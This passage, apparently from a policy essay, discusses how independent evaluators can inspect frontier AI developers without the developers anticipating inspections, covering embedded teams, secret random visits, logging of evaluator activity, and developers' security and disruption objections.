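The Illinois law gives private auditors no power to force entry. It also lets a developer impose security protocols, including review on its own premises and limits on taking notes or copying materials. The law appears to allow an auditor to ask for a contract clause that lets her arrive on any working day, but the developer doesn't have to agree to it.

### Evaluators who stay on site

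Embedded evaluators avoid the timing problem if they stay all year. The developer has no arrival to anticipate, so it would have to behave well all the time rather than only during inspections. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

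If a six-week pilot assessment has published dates, the company knows that evaluators will be absent for the other 46 weeks. If they came for six separate weeks, drawn in secret, each week would have a 6/52, or 11.5 percent, chance of being inspected. That would deter a violation confined to one week if the penalty were at least 7.7 times the gain and evaluators always detected the violation when present. Secret dates are clearly better for the same number of working days, but permanent presence covers every week.

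Even a permanent team can look at only a small part of a large company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. The company may therefore still be able to anticipate where permanent evaluators will look.

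Suppose a team can examine a tenth of a company's projects each week. If it always examines the most prominent ones, staff on an obscure project can expect to avoid inspection. If it instead picks projects at random each week, every project has a 10 percent chance of being examined that week, and a project that lasts ten weeks has a 65 percent chance of being examined at least once. The team could also split its time equally between randomly chosen projects and whatever worries it most. This would lower the ten-week chance of random selection to about 40 percent, but every project would still have some chance of being examined.

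The company might also find out what the evaluators are reading. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's hardware, and companies can normally record which files people open on their systems. They can normally also record tests run through their API, which software uses to send questions to a model. OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026). The EU's power to have logging switched off directly addresses this problem. Evaluators without that power could open many more files than they need, so that the company can't tell which ones they are studying.

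Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. A visiting team has less time to form such ties, but it understands the company less well and may not know where to look. The two approaches work well together, because permanent evaluators can keep the lists of runs, logs and staff up to date, and a separate team can arrive without notice to check items drawn from those lists.

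### The developers' case for notice

Developers' strongest argument is security. A hostile government or criminal group could use a stolen copy of a model's weights without safeguards, and every additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, they probed METR's public systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Developers also worry about trade secrets. Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly for this reason, though Anthropic had since become more open.

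An unexpected visit could also disrupt work. Large training runs link thousands of chips so closely that removing one can stop all the others until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. Staff have to escort inspectors, find records and explain unfamiliar systems, and the people best able to do this are often running the experiments. Inspectors who arrive during a security incident may take staff away from dealing with it.

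These are good reasons for preparation, but most of them do not require the developer to know the date. The developer can clear the inspectors, approve their equipment and agree safety rules months ahead. Inspectors can avoid interrupting a training run by reading a chip's records when the run next saves a copy. A rota of staff can be ready to receive inspectors on any working day. The developer can have a right to postpone a visit during an emergency, provided it reports every postponement and the inspectors can check the reason afterwards.

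A rota is a modest burden for companies of this size. If two employees have to be available to escort inspectors on all of the roughly 250 working days in a year, and inspectors come on ten, the two can do their usual work on the other 240. The inspectors could also telephone an hour before they arrive to give the escorts time to reach the gate. An hour is long enough to delete a file, so this works best when the developer has already lodged hashes of its records.
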